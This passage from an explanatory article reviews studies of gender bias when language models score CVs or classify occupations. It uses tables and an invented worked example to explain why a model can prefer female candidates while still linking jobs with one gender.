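The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between genders. It was also negligible when the models scored each CV separately, from 1 to 10. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than gender.

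Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, used a design between choosing directly among candidates and scoring each CV separately. They generated 2,350 CVs for each of six occupations in Mexico and had GPT-4o score them from 1 to 10 in batches of ten. They then changed the first name and stated gender on every CV, shuffled the batches and had GPT-4o score them again.

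The second column of the table averages the results for CVs that started as women's and CVs that started as men's, which cancels any general rise or fall in scores between the two rounds. The last column gives women's share of the top-scoring 5% of CVs in the first round, when women made up about half of each group.

| Occupation | Score as a woman minus score as a man | Women among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
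| Primary school teacher | +0.27 | 63.6% |
| Nurse | +0.25 | 72.0% |
| Cleaning supervisor | +0.14 | 63.6% |
| Chief financial officer | +0.09 | 54.2% |
| Software developer | +0.08 | 49.2% |
| Truck driver | −0.04 | 48.3% |

GPT-4o favoured the female version in five of the six occupations, most strongly in teaching and nursing. The difference for truck drivers is small enough to be chance. (The paper's introduction says that software developers lost points when presented as women, but its results table shows the opposite.)

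Differences of a quarter of a point can matter when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. The top 5% contains about 117 CVs, so chance can move women's share by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Women's share is outside that range for nurses, teachers and cleaning supervisors, but not for chief financial officers.

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb audited four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs advertised in India, varying the candidates' qualifications. In one test, the models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 under each of 80 Indian names. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes made no significant difference to the scores.

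Another test used 400 first names from five racial or ethnic groups, with equal numbers of women's and men's names. Three models showed no significant differences between any combinations of ethnicity and gender, but Nemotron showed 29. Nemotron's median score for one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper doesn't report a general preference for women.

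Yet all four models strongly linked gender with occupation when Roy and colleagues prompted them to invent names for workers. Women's names made up at most 0.24% of those for orthopaedic surgeons and at least 91% of those for obstetricians and gynaecologists. A model can therefore strongly associate a job with one gender without a detectable effect on average scores for that job.

Scoring candidates one at a time may explain much of the difference between these studies. Rozado also found almost no effect of gender when models scored CVs separately, but a clear one when they had to choose between two similar CVs. Gender may work as a tie-breaker when the qualifications don't settle the choice. For the same reason, results from biographies may not apply to full CVs. Half the biographies in Bias in Bios have 72 tokens or fewer, while Rozado asked for CVs of 300 to 800 words, which leave less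 doubt about what a person does.

### Records of actual applicants

The candidates in those experiments were invented. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 records of real candidates and the jobs they were considered for. The records included self-reported gender and whether the candidate succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. After the researchers removed names and other personal details, nine language models scored each candidate's fit for the job.

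Anzenberg and colleagues counted candidates who scored at or above the median as selected. The ratio of the lower gender's selection rate to the higher one's ranged from 0.85 to 0.997, always above the four-fifths threshold. The gender with the higher rate varied by model. Llama 4 Maverick selected 51.8% of women and 55.8% of men, while GPT-4o selected 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men.

This test is closer to practice, but it can't isolate the effect of gender, because the women and men had different résumés and applied for different jobs. The researchers also work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, and in the paper they promote the company's product over the language models.

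Their data would allow a more direct comparison with biography audits. An auditor could compare the share of successful women that a model selected with the share of successful men it selected, and the difference would be a TPR gap for hiring. But success in these records depends on employers' decisions, so the labels could contain employers' biases.

Human review doesn't necessarily remove a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on résumé screening in which biased recommendations from language models changed reviewers' decisions.

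### How both patterns can be true

A preference for female candidates seems to contradict a classifier that misses female surgeons, but one model can do both. Suppose that its score for a match between a person and an occupation includes a general bonus for women and an adjustment for how strongly it associates women with the job. In this invented example, a man with the same text gets neither:

| | General bonus | Adjustment for the occupation | Total |
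|---|---|---|---|
| Woman as surgeon | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Woman as physician | +3 | 0 | +3 |

When a hospital asks the model to choose between a woman and a man for a surgeon's job, the woman has a 1-point advantage. When an auditor asks the model for her occupation, it compares "surgeon" with "physician" for the same woman. The general bonus for women applies to both labels and cancels out, so "surgeon" scores 2 points lower than "physician". Hiring tests can therefore detect a general preference for women, while TPR gaps depend on how the model's association between gender and occupation differs across occupations.

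Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (October 2026) provide some evidence in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that these two parts can change separately. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model had only been pretrained. Post-training added three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check.

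The researchers asked each copy to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each worker's occupation and education but not their gender, so the model had to assume one. Another language model then inferred the gender from each of the 9,600 stories. When checked on stories whose prompts had stated the gender, it was right 90.5% of the time.

The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The three margins of error overlap, so it is less certain that the later stages added to the increase.

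Occupation had a much larger effect. Compared with artists, the odds of a female worker were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The table applies these ratios to an invented starting point, in which the base model makes half of all artists women:

| Occupation | Women in stories, base model | Women in stories, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 89% | 96% |
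| Artist | 50% | 76% |
| Engineer | 19% | 42% |
| Carpenter | 0.6% | 1.8% |

After post-training, women become more common in every occupation, but the order of the occupations by share of women stays the same. These ratios come from a statistical model in which post-training multiplies the odds of a female worker by the same factor in every occupation, so they can't show whether the stereotypes weakened slightly. But Gadhia and colleagues found that mostly male occupations remained the least likely to get a female worker.

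In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already defaulted to a female worker more often than American employment figures would justify in nearly all of them, so post-training didn't create the whole tilt towards women. The cause of the increase during post-training is unclear. In the data for its first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

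This evidence comes from one fairly small model that was writing stories, not choosing candidates. It makes the explanation plausible for the hiring results, but doesn't show that post-training caused the preference in the models Rozado tested. A stronger test would have the same model label biographies and choose between matched CVs at every stage of its training. If the explanation is right, post-training should increase the preference for women in choosing between CVs without necessarily changing the TPR gaps in labelling biographies.

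### Search first, then shortlist

An employer may use both kinds of system in sequence, with one finding surgeons online and another choosing among them. The 2019 bag-of-words classifier multiplied the ratio of women to men among surgeons by about 0.77. The average preference in the CV experiment corresponds to odds of 1.32 in favour of women. If a shortlisting model applied those odds to the surgeons the classifier found, the two effects would almost exactly cancel:

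0.77 × 1.32 = 1.02

(The preference would probably be weaker for surgeons, since it tended to be weaker in mostly male professions.)

Women's share of the shortlist would then match their share of all surgeons, and someone who audited only the shortlist would find nothing wrong. But the search would still have missed 45.5% of female surgeons and 29% of male surgeons. The preference at the second step would help only the women the search had already found.
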